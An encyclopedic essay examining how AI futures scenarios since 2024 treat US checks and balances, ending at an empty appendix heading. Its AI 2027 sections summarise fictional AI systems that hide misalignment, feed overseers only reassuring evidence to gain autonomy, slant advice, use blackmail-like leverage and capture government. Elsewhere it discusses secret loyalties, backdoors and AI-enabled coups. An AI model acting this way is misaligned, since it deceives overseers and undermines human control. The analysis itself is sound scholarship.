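# United States Democratic Backsliding in AI Futures Scenarios Since 2024

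## What democratic backsliding and AI futures scenarios are

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a democracy's elections, rights or checks on power by people who already hold office. An AI futures scenario is a concrete story, with dates, of how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what might follow. Research institutes, governments and AI companies have published many of these stories since 2024, most of them set mainly in the United States. A story about American AI nearly always includes a president, so it depends on assumptions, stated or not, about what a president can do and who could prevent it.

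### Coups, self-coups and slower methods

Bermeo, a political scientist at Oxford, defined backsliding broadly in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) as the weakening or removal by state actors of any institution that sustains an existing democracy, but warned that so wide a term means little until someone specifies what it covers. Bermeo identified six varieties in three pairs, each with a blunt form that has become rarer and a subtler one that has persisted or spread. Open-ended military coups have given way to "promissory" coups, whose leaders promise to restore democracy soon, as Thailand's did in 2006. Leaders now dismantle constitutions piece by piece instead of suspending them outright. Politicians used to stuff ballot boxes on election day, but now they keep rivals off the ballot or pack the electoral commission months ahead.

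On this broad definition, a coup is a kind of backsliding. Much later scholarship reserves the term for the gradual damage that elected leaders do to democracy. That sense is more useful for the United States, where the current concern is about presidents rather than generals.

In an ordinary coup, people who do not hold the top office take it illegally. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, scholars of authoritarian politics, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that the classic example is Chile in 1973, when the army under Augusto Pinochet ousted Salvador Allende's government.

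In a self-coup, a leader who holds office legally seizes full power illegally. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted one on 3 December 2024, declaring martial law and sending special forces to the National Assembly and the election commission. According to the German research institute GIGA (2025), the troops arrived late, civilians physically blocked them, and 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in after six hours. The Constitutional Court upheld his impeachment the following April, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). He has appealed.

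Executive aggrandizement is backsliding in which elected leaders remove checks on their power step by step, often by legal means. Bermeo's main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. A vote or a statute authorized each step. Bermeo considers this the defining feature of executive aggrandizement because it lets the leader claim a democratic mandate for the change.

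Legality distinguishes a self-coup from aggrandizement. Chin and Wright leave Bolivia in 2017 off their list of self-coups because Evo Morales got past presidential term limits with the approval of the legislature and the courts. They include Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the 2020 election, though they write that self-coups typically do not happen in long-established democracies like the United States. But a leader who first wins control of the highest court can have it approve an act that would otherwise count as a self-coup.

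Bermeo counted five executive coups in democracies in the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013, and concluded that the method was dying out. Chin and Wright found that about a third of the 46 self-coups and attempts by elected leaders since 1945 took place in the decade before they wrote. Some of the difference may reflect a real reversal. But Bermeo counted only leaders who suspended the constitution outright, and only about one in five self-coup leaders in the later dataset suspends or annuls it, so a good part of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions.

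The two methods also fail for different reasons. By Chin and Wright's count, more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed, and most of the failures occur when military and party elites defect. Aggrandizement requires less military support but more votes in parliament, in the courts and in elections, and voters can reverse it. In April 2026 Hungarian voters ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power and gave the opposition nearly 70 per cent of the seats in parliament, though Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) leaves open how far they had also rejected his model.

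In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list both coups and democratic backsliding as ways AI could concentrate political power. They reason that rulers have always depended on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could do the coalition's work.

### The American checks

A president who tried any of this in the United States would run into several obstacles, which together make up the country's checks and balances:

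- Congress can stop a president from raising taxes, spending money or making new law alone, and it can remove a president from office.
- The courts can stop a president from using powers that neither the Constitution nor a statute grants.
- Elections can stop a president, or the president's party, from holding on to office after voters have turned against them.
- Independent agencies, whose heads Congress meant to shield from dismissal at will, can stop a president from using regulation to reward friends and punish critics.
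- The civil service can stop a president from staffing the government with loyalists, so long as the law protects career officials from dismissal for their politics.
- Military obedience to law can stop a president from turning troops on legislators, judges or voters.
- Federalism can stop a president from running elections and local policing from Washington, because the states control them.

How well each of these checks works depends on rulings and habits that change. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down sweeping tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. Rice, in *The Supreme Court Draws the Line at Trump’s Tariffs*, stresses that the Court based its decision on the Constitution giving the taxing power to Congress. The Court used its own check on the president to enforce one held by Congress.

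Four months later, on 29 June, the same Court removed a check on the president when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had supported many other independent agencies. In a separate, narrow ruling that day, the Court sided with an official of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, finding that the administration had not let her argue her case before firing her, according to Bomboy (2026) in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

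Losing one check on the president can weaken another. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who say the government fired them unlawfully. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Supreme Court had already issued emergency rulings letting Trump remove members of that board, so career officials now depend partly on people the president can replace to protect them.

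The military check is the hardest to judge in advance because it depends on how officers act during the crisis. In South Korea some soldiers stalled or refused, but GIGA found that significant parts of the deployed units carried out unlawful orders, after Yoon had placed officers personally loyal to him in leading commands.

### Forecasts, sets of alternatives and recommendations

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes scenarios as structured narratives, informed by evidence, that explore a range of plausible futures, and says they are not predictions. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, includes predictions because practitioners do, though it notes that some of the field's founders would have refused to call a prediction a scenario. It sorts scenarios by the question a user wants answered: "what will happen?" for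 forecasts, "what can happen?" for sets of alternatives, and "how can we reach a given target?" for recommendations. A single study can combine these types.

The main AI texts include forecasts, sets of alternative scenarios and recommendations. *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a forecast that branches into two endings. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) set out five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, published that July for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The British government published its own set of five on 15 June 2026. *2028* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic released on 14 May, sets out two scenarios for the contest between the United States and China, but it uses them to argue for what would keep America ahead, so it is partly a recommendation. *AI 2040* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July and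 calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", describes how governments could delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task) until 2040.

Teams produce sets of alternative scenarios through a fairly mechanical procedure. The British team began its original set with five critical uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and had experts vote for the final five. The 2026 update uses six uncertainties. The Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 candidate parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold. These gave 512 combinations, which its team filtered and grouped into about ten storylines before settling on the published five. Neither group assigned likelihoods to its scenarios.

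As a side effect, factors left off the list have no reason to vary between scenarios. The six British uncertainties do not include any country's domestic political order. That is understandable in a tool for British departments, but it leaves them with no scenario built around a change in how the US government works. The Centre's published parameters do not include whether Congress or the courts can restrain a president. The 2024 presidential election does appear, but the team set it aside as an "upstream" driver, which affects conditions through matters like export controls and the rivalry with China. The five futures do not make clear whether their writers think American institutions are solid or did not consider them.

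### A test for unstated defaults

No author can write down every assumption behind a story, and most of those assumptions do not matter. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002) describes a way to find the ones that do, developed first for the US military and then for companies and public bodies. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan fails without it, vulnerable if plausible events could overturn it, and implicit if the planners never spelled it out. Assumptions with all three properties cause the nasty surprises. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to depend on the boom continuing indefinitely. The head of planning was surprised, and the market began to fall before the company had finished considering the problem.

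Dewar also describes how an organisation can forget an assumption because everyone in it accepts it. The assumption that the American constitution works could easily be forgotten in this way.

The same method works on a scenario, one institution at a time. The first step is to imagine the institution failing and check whether the story still reaches its ending. If it doesn't, the plot needs the institution to work. If the authors neither say so nor describe what happens when the institution fails, then the assumption that it works is an unstated default.

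In an invented plot set in 2029, the president orders the leading AI company in March to give its newest model only to the Pentagon. A federal judge blocks the order in April, and the company releases the model to the public in June.

The June release in this plot depends on a judge willing to rule, higher courts that leave the ruling in place, and an administration that obeys it. The plot includes the judge but doesn't establish that the administration obeys, and it leaves out what the company would do if the Pentagon took the model anyway. Obedience is therefore an unstated default, even though the plot includes a court. The omission of Congress matters little here because Congress plays no part in the events between March and June.

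Small changes to the plot produce the four ways in which a scenario can treat American democracy.

| Treatment | Is the condition stated? | Is its failure described? | Change to the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | No | No | None |
| Assumed openly | Yes | No | A note adds that the administration obeys court orders throughout |
| Changed by AI during the story | Yes, by showing it give way | Yes, with AI as a cause | The Pentagon's AI agents copy the model within minutes, before any judge has read the complaint |
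| Already weakened at the start | Yes, as something already lost | Yes, as background | By 2029 the administration has ignored several such rulings, so the company hands the model over without suing |

A long scenario can fit in more than one row. For example, it might explicitly assume that elections go ahead but not mention whether the army would obey an order to stop them. The first question also requires some judgment, because careful readers can disagree about how much a plot depends on a given institution.

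An unstated default causes different problems in different kinds of text. In a forecast, it is a hidden prediction that may turn out wrong. In a set of alternatives, it narrows the range of futures that readers prepare for. A recommendation may reasonably include working institutions as part of its plan, but it should then list them among the things somebody has to secure. In a comment under the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader similarly requested at least a list of its political assumptions. The reader was mainly concerned with whether politicians would see AI as a race with China, and why the government would not simply take over the AI companies.

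## Scenarios that assume American institutions keep working

The scenarios from Anthropic and in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* vary widely, including in who leads in AI and whether there is a war, but none has an American president use the office to weaken elections, Congress or the courts. Anthropic sets domestic politics aside in one sentence. *The future of AI* includes a president in all five of its stories but leaves out most of the political system around the president.

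### A contest between two countries

Anthropic's two futures begin with the same American government but differ in how firmly it enforces its trade rules and how far American AI is ahead of China's. In the first, officials have closed the loopholes in export controls on advanced chips and disrupted "distillation attacks", in which Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. American models lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028, and the gap is growing. In the second, officials have done neither. Chinese models trail by a few months, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

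Anthropic wants responsibility for AI to rest with "democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes". In the good future it describes, democracies write the rules and the leading AI systems protect civil liberties. The authoritarian regime it discusses is nearly always the Chinese Communist Party. In one sentence, Anthropic extends its concern to "any powerful authoritarian political systems". Read literally, that phrase would include an authoritarian United States, but Anthropic never applies it that way.

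Anthropic's essay comes closest to discussing democratic backsliding in its list of four fronts on which the two countries compete: model quality, adoption at home, distribution abroad and resilience. Resilience here means which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. Anthropic calls stability, cohesion and good policymaking a critical advantage, but says it will not focus on them in this essay. The essay does not discuss whether American officeholders might weaken the checks on their own power.

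Like Stead and Hobbs, Anthropic thinks AI may free rulers from depending on other people, in this case the enforcers who watch and punish the population. Oddly, the company applies this point only to Beijing, though the mechanism would work in any country. An American president with the same systems would also need fewer agents, prosecutors and soldiers willing to cooperate.

The good future assumes, without saying so, that the American constitution still works. Nearly all of its events could happen even if, by 2028, an American president were ignoring court orders and using AI to monitor opponents. Chips would still not reach China, and the American lead would still grow. But the ending is called good only because democracies are leading, and that would no longer be true. A long American lead might even make matters worse, since no other democracy would have comparable systems. Neither future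 mentions the US presidential election on 7 November 2028.

### Presidents who act alone

The Centre arranged its five scenarios along two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development. Either AI takes over much of AI research and progress accelerates, or progress levels off and yields narrower tools. Either one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced systems. Each scenario splits into two endings.

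| Scenario | Endings | What readers see of American government |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | A newly elected president promises to stamp out AI crime |
| Big AI | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | The executive restricts the most powerful freely downloadable models |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | Presidents negotiate with China, and in one ending the country signs a global treaty |
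| Arms race | Hot war; Multipolar world | The president starts a secret AI project, and Congress holds hearings |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | Officials join company boards, and later AI systems run most things |

The paper does warn, as one of its five main takeaways, that AI may centralise power on an unprecedented scale among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. But it focuses on the harm to other countries, and above all to the European Union. That is natural for a think tank writing for European policymakers, who have more reason to worry about American control of AI than about who holds power within the United States.

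No American court appears in any of the ten endings. Congress appears by name once, in 2027, when it questions officials and chief executives about the secret project and learns very little. Elections happen but are not shown. In Unstable pause, the head of the leading AI company meets a "newly inaugurated" president in July 2031, although the constitutional calendar puts inaugurations in January 2029 and January 2033. A vice president could have taken over mid-term, but Unstable pause mentions no vacancy. The date is probably a slip, which would be easy to make because nothing in the plot depends on the vote.

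Some of the endings depend heavily on institutions that never appear in them. In Licensed utopia, the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that limits advanced AI to licensed companies and charges them a 25 per cent AI tax, which the treaty nations share. Under the US Constitution a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators could block this one. A president might try to avoid the Senate by calling the deal an executive agreement, but the tax would still need Congress. If Congress refuses, the licensing regime loses the country with the leading AI companies, and the ending can't happen as described. The scenario includes neither vote, so it assumes congressional consent without saying so.

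Big AI has the opposite requirement. In one ending, the United States restricts open models through "executive legislation", which does not exist in American law. In the other, the president issues an executive order that bars cloud providers, including foreign ones, from hosting the largest training runs for open models. The plot depends on no federal judge suspending that order, because the loss of open alternatives helps a few American firms hold Europe to ransom.

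The Centre's scenarios tacitly assume a president who can act quickly and alone, whom nobody at home stops, and who never uses that freedom against domestic opponents. This is not quite the same as assuming that American institutions work, and a reader could reasonably doubt that all three conditions would hold together for a decade.

*Take-off* is a partial exception, since self-government gives way there. In "The cognitive revolution", AI systems make the decisions and consult humans for guidance, while something close to a world government forms around them. In "Loss of control", drones assassinate political and corporate leaders on several continents, and emergency elections bring in successors who all want the same crash programme of robot building. Both endings belong with the scenarios in which AI changes democracy during the story. But the AI systems cause the change, it reaches every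 country at once, and no official gains from it.

None of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings contains an American coup or a slower dismantling of American checks and balances, though the authors knew about these possibilities. In its background material, the Centre describes research by Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford, on how a head of state or chief executive could use AI to take control of critical institutions. The Centre explains singular loyalty, the open obedience of an institution's AI systems to its leader alone, and warns that automated militaries could make a coup possible "even in established democracies". The team also consulted Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought researchers.

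Their method explains part of the gap. The Centre for Future Generations left out a world with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. It said it did this because misuse was more useful for policymakers to think about and because it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because such a world was unlikely. Readers can therefore infer little from the absence of backsliding about how probable the team thought it was. Backsliding may have been left out for similar reasons, although the team does not say that anyone proposed it.

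### Aschenbrenner's case for the constitutional checks

An earlier and very influential text, *Situational Awareness*, does defend the assumption. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published this series of essays on the approach of superintelligence in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the American government would be running the effort to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and the core researchers to move to a secure site.

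Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will be a military weapon, so either the government or the heads of private companies must command it. A chief executive with sole control of it, he argues, could plausibly overthrow the government. He acknowledges that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but says that laws, courts, checks and balances, and shared norms prevent this, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. These safeguards have lasted for centuries, he argues, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was presumably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

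Aschenbrenner calls the argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted institutions that had survived long use over ones designed on paper. He also says that the need for government holds "regardless of the Administration". He thus states his assumption openly and gives a reason for it. The assumption is also modest in some respects, since he doubts that a government project would be competent and recommends it only as the least bad choice.

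The argument is strong as a comparison with the companies of 2024, but weaker as a prediction that the old checks would restrain the new project. One difficulty comes from Aschenbrenner's own forecast that the entire American arsenal will be obsolete by the early 2030s and need replacing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes another chapter, in which he expects militaries to build AI into critical systems and drop their promises to keep a human in the loop. An order to such a force would pass through far fewer people able to refuse it. Our two centuries of experience are with institutions staffed by humans. Engineers could perhaps train military AI to reject illegal orders, but the Constitution would not automatically provide this safeguard, so somebody would have to decide to add it and then check that it worked.

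Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons has a similar limit. He points out that Americans control the government's warheads through a chain of command and don't arm private companies to balance the government. But a president cannot use a warhead to read critics' messages or to run a federal department whose staff have resigned. A president could use superintelligence to do both, so it would test the checks on presidential power in ways that nuclear weapons never did.

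Congress might also matter less than Aschenbrenner supposed. He thought it would probably have to take part, because of the sums involved and to provide checks and balances. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Defense Production Act already lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president direct the distribution of essential supplies. Applying the act to computing power might in effect ban training advanced models outside a government project. If so, a president could create much of The Project without new legislation.

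*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) agrees with Aschenbrenner that China is a serious rival, that speed is essential, and that there should be a government project. But it does not share his Burkean confidence in existing institutions. It says that traditional checks and balances were not designed for such a concentration of power, and calls for new mechanisms, modelled on the nuclear chain of command, to prevent any one person or group from using the technology unchecked.

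*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from July 2024, argues that describing AI as a matter of national security favours extraordinary measures and helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner says he is only predicting. If that is right, the argument for The Project could weaken the institutions it relies on, because judges and legislators tend to defer to presidents in emergencies.

### Reasons for leaving regime change out

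Scenario writers nonetheless have good reasons to hold institutions constant, some of which they give themselves. The simplest is that each added question multiplies the number of possible scenarios. One more yes-or-no question, about American institutions, would have doubled the Centre's 512 combinations. The team aimed for at most ten narratives so as not to overwhelm readers, so any branch about the Supreme Court would have displaced one about something else.

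The British Government Office for Science makes a related choice for a different reason, leaving policy interventions out of its scenarios because officials are meant to use the scenarios to test policies. A scenario in which the government has already responded well would not help them decide how to respond. The Office makes this point only about policy, but one could infer a similar reason for holding constitutions fixed, since it is easier to judge whether an export rule works if the rest of the government doesn't change.

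Anthropic says it left out presidential power to stay focused. It wrote about chips and model theft because it wanted particular laws and enforcement budgets, and discussing presidential power would not have helped it get them.

Another likely reason, though none of these authors gives it, is that Anthropic needs readers in both parties. It credits the last three administrations for export controls, praises the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI, and asks both Congress and the executive to act. A scenario in which the president becomes a danger would have lost it part of that audience. This explanation fits the Centre less well, because it has no such audience to protect. In *Independence Day 2026*, published by a German research institute, Lars Brozus imagines the United States on its 250th anniversary as a democracy in name only. The piece has nothing to do with AI, and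 Brozus calls it a deliberate exaggeration, but it shows that a foresight writer can treat the future of American democracy as uncertain.

The second unstated reason is time, since constitutions usually take more than two years to change and Anthropic published its scenarios two years before the date in their title. But change can be faster, as Turkey's swift removal of judges in 2014 showed. Short timelines also weaken the checks, because a court that takes a year to decide may be ruling on a model that its owners have already replaced. And most of the Centre's stories run to 2029 or later, with several lasting until 2032.

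The third unstated reason, and probably the best, is the historical record. Long-established democracies rarely collapse, so a forecaster with no special information should expect them to survive. This supports leaving a coup out of a single most likely story, but it is a much weaker reason to leave one out of a set of ten endings that includes a nuclear standoff and AI systems that colonise other stars.

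All of these reasons justify holding American institutions constant only if the other changes in a scenario would not affect those institutions. AI would affect them if it could do the work of officials whose cooperation a president now needs, and both Anthropic and the Centre describe how it could. Their scenarios can still help answer narrower questions, such as whether export controls would slow China down, but they are a poor guide to whether the winner would still be a democracy.

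### Could a democracy win the race and remain one?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it probably could not. They start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They conclude that racing would risk war with a rival that sees defeat coming, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy at home.

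The third danger is a coup. If a system can defeat the armed forces of a great power, whoever controls it can also defeat any opposition inside their own country. A small group would control it, whether a company, the head of the project or part of the national security establishment. A coup by that group would be much more likely to succeed, and democracy would survive only through the group's goodwill and competence. Racing makes this worse because the work has to be fast and secret, which leaves the public and its representatives little chance to shape it. The Centre for Future Generations' Arms race includes all of these conditions. Only 200 people know about the project at first, and congressional hearings reveal almost nothing, yet nobody in the story uses the project at home.

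Amadori and colleagues make the same point more briefly. They warn of "snap coups" by whoever controls superintelligence, and add that an engineer or hacker might gain that control through a hidden backdoor. They cite Katzke and Futerman in support, so the two papers should not count as independent findings.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would prefer mutual restraint, and illustrate this with a small game. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (10 rather than 2), and by racing if it expects its rival to race (1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each side wants to cooperate if it is confident that the other will, which is why they emphasize verification so heavily.

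The low score for racing alone reflects the dangers of winning, including the loss of democracy. This argument has a serious gap, because it assigns the scores to states, while leaders make the decisions. The domestic danger that Katzke and Futerman describe may be real, but it deters only leaders who want to avoid it. A president who expected to control the superintelligence personally might not mind the end of democratic checks at all. If such a president valued winning alone at 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The rival, knowing this, would race as well, so one leader of this kind is enough to destroy the cooperative outcome.

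The objection also depends on the decisive military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument. If AI improves gradually and spreads between countries, whoever controls it gains less power, both abroad and at home. Anthropic's good future is more gradual than the race they criticise. The company expects competition to continue with no end point, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their objection therefore applies more directly to Aschenbrenner than to Anthropic.

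Katzke and Futerman's argument is incomplete even as a reply to Aschenbrenner. He compared a government project with private companies, whereas they compare it with an international agreement not to build superintelligence. They acknowledge that a company in sole control would threaten democracy for the same reasons. Someone who thought an agreement impossible could accept everything they say about concentrated power and still choose the government, but would need to explain how to divide control within the project, for instance by requiring several officials to approve its most dangerous uses. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race would leave time for such work, but they do not show that it is impossible.

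They also agree with the people they criticise that an American-led world would be better than one led by China or Russia, "assuming the US maintains this character", meaning its liberal and democratic character. They see superintelligence as the threat to that character. They do not consider a country whose courts and Congress have already lost ground before the project begins, where the same group would meet less resistance and might be able to overcome it with a less powerful system.

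## AI 2027 and its Oversight Committee

Katzke and Futerman warned that the small group in charge of a superintelligence project could end democracy in its own country. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) centers on such a group, the Oversight Committee, whose members are technology executives and government officials who together control the leading American AI project. In October 2027 the committee votes on whether to keep using an AI system that some of the project's researchers distrust, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems capture the American government from within and later kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control and the 2028 election goes ahead, but its fairness depends on how the committee's members vote.

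### A committee set up by contract

The scenario's leading company is the fictional OpenBrain, which starts out three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. By August 2027 its AI systems do most of its research, and the White House is preoccupied with staying ahead of China. The administration wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and exposes a spy. It also draws up a contingency plan to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain. AI 2027 mentions neither a warrant for the wiretaps nor any consultation with Congress.

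In September, researchers at OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4, the company's newest system, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. Congress subpoenas administration officials, executives and members of the research team, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say stopping AI is their top priority. But neither of the scenario's two endings describes a hearing or shows Congress learning anything from the subpoenas.

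In AI 2027, administration officials worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, so they expand the company's government contract to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense protests from OpenBrain's staff, the only successful resistance it meets that month.

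According to a footnote, the contract dates from 2026 and is an OTA, a flexible federal agreement exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. Congress does not vote on the committee, no statute defines its powers, and the Senate confirms none of its members. The government and the company could change any of the committee's rules by amending the contract again.

### How the slowdown ending concentrates power

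After the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker system whose reasoning humans can follow. As a result, the company loses its lead over DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival. To regain the lead, the President negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies, who agree to a "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

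In a note to the August plan, AI 2027 predicts "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the rival chief executives resist. In November they accept token payments for the computing power and file no lawsuits, so no judge has to decide whether the act allows this. An executive might well prefer a share in controlling superintelligence to years in court. But AI 2027 doesn't account for the shareholders, who would have their own reasons to sue over token payments for some of the most valuable equipment in the world.

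*AI 2027 response*, a critique posted online, argues that other large American companies, such as Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, would probably remain significant and that their political influence would complicate nationalisation. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered that influence and rated it weak. In their scenario, the trailing companies lobby in July 2027 for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support.

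The merged project's new leaders are chief executives and officials, overseen by the President, and a few of them begin to fantasise about taking over the world. AI 2027 imagines how they would justify this to themselves, with the executives and the President each able to cite the other as the reason to move quickly. An executive fears that the President will order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, and concludes that the company has to act first. A President reflects that nobody voted for the chief executive, and plans an executive order "to reassert democratic authority".

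The most dangerous option open to committee members is to give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it covertly obeys someone other than the people it appears to serve. Nobody tries this, because some members have scruples and others fear that their allies would betray them. A secret loyalty would also be hard to hide, because engineers who can read an AI's reasoning well enough to find misaligned goals can also find hidden loyalties.

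That obstacle does not last. Safer-3, in use by February 2028, has a more advanced design that humans can no longer read directly, so they rely on an older AI to check it. By the election, the project is running Safer-4, a superintelligence for which other AIs did most of the safety testing. *AI 2027* discusses what this means for misalignment but not for secret loyalties.

Since nobody dares to seize control outright, the would-be plotters wait, and the committee writes down who may do what:

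- The committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the President.
- The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the written document that says whom an AI model should obey and by what rules.
- The AIs give formal orders of the committee priority over the orders of any one project leader, and a project leader's orders priority over those of other staff.
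- The AIs should refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of all conversations with the models, apart from consumers' data, and so can the members' staff and AI assistants.

These rules make sense for a group whose members distrust one another. A President who asked the AI for help in removing a chief executive would leave a record that the chief executive could read. But the rules do not protect anyone outside the committee. Congress, the courts and the public cannot see the logs, and the rules would not stop the full committee from approving a Spec that placed it above the law. In March 2028 the members ask whether there should be safeguards against the committee becoming too power-hungry, but they mostly avoid the question because they have more urgent concerns.

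### The 2028 election

The Vice President is running to succeed the President, and most voters want AI development to stop, so the campaign stresses that the administration prevented OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence. The project creates a superintelligence the following month, while its researchers disagree about whether it is aligned and some beg for more time.

Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee has to decide who may use it. Its members support different candidates, and the shared logs prevent any of them from getting advice in secret. Some argue that a sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want, since that helps the public as well as the government. Others reply that the same argument applies to every candidate. The committee gives both major parties equal access. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this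 partly to some members' idealism and partly to an unspoken threat of whistleblowing. The members also expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee chose the next president.

In September, voters at town halls ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. The Vice President alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand the system, without mentioning that the President and several of his allies belong to it. The opposing candidate wants Congress to control the AI, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. This answer satisfies most of the public. The Vice President, who trailed badly in March, now leads by five points and wins easily in November.

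"AI 2027" calls the election "mostly fair", which seems generous. Both candidates can ask for the same advice, but only the Vice President belongs to an administration that can act on it before the vote. In May the government also releases a small version of Safer-4 to the public, with undisclosed instructions to improve how people feel about AI. AI's unpopularity was the Vice President's greatest weakness, so the release amounts to secret help for one side, whether or not anyone intended it.

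The peace treaty with China creates a similar problem. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a public treaty that hides a second bargain to divide the resources of outer space between them. Safer-4 reports the whole arrangement to the White House. Voters know only the public version, which delights them and raises the Vice President's poll numbers. AI 2027 describes the hidden instructions and the secret bargain but does not connect either one to the fairness of the election. It also does not mention a Senate vote on the treaty.

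After the election, the government runs a superintelligent surveillance system used mostly against real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations "smooths over a lot of possible dissent". Around 2030 the AIs organise a bloodless coup in China, followed by democratic elections there. Countries join a world government called the United Nations but obviously under American control. By this point, it isn't clear that Americans could vote out the people in charge of the AI, or that they would know whom to blame.

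### The same institutions in the race ending

In the race ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 soon learns which evidence would alarm or reassure the committee and supplies only the reassuring kind, so the committee gives it more autonomy. When China offers major concessions for a pause, most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while winning, and the President agrees.

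By December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and nearly everyone with access does so for hours a day. It subtly slants its advice and trades favours, for example by telling one politician what a certain senator would like in return for cooperation. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could plausibly attempt an open coup at this point, but it prefers to work through the existing institutions because humans could still switch it off. It mostly obeys the law and resorts to something like blackmail only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out.

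The race ending looks much like executive aggrandizement, except that AIs gain the power instead of an executive. Officials keep their titles and approve each step, and no single step is alarming enough to provoke resistance. By late 2029 the AIs have captured political institutions so thoroughly that most people would not resist even if the AIs turned on them. The race ending never mentions the November 2028 election. It presumably takes place, but the plot doesn't depend on who wins, since Agent-5 would advise either candidate.

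Although the two endings have different outcomes, in both a few people or AIs control the systems on which everyone else depends, while elections and legislatures continue. *AI 2027* draws this comparison in a note to the race ending, using the term "Conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where it means a generation able to shape all later ones as it pleases. The note identifies the Conditioners as Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and as the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

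### What the appendices add

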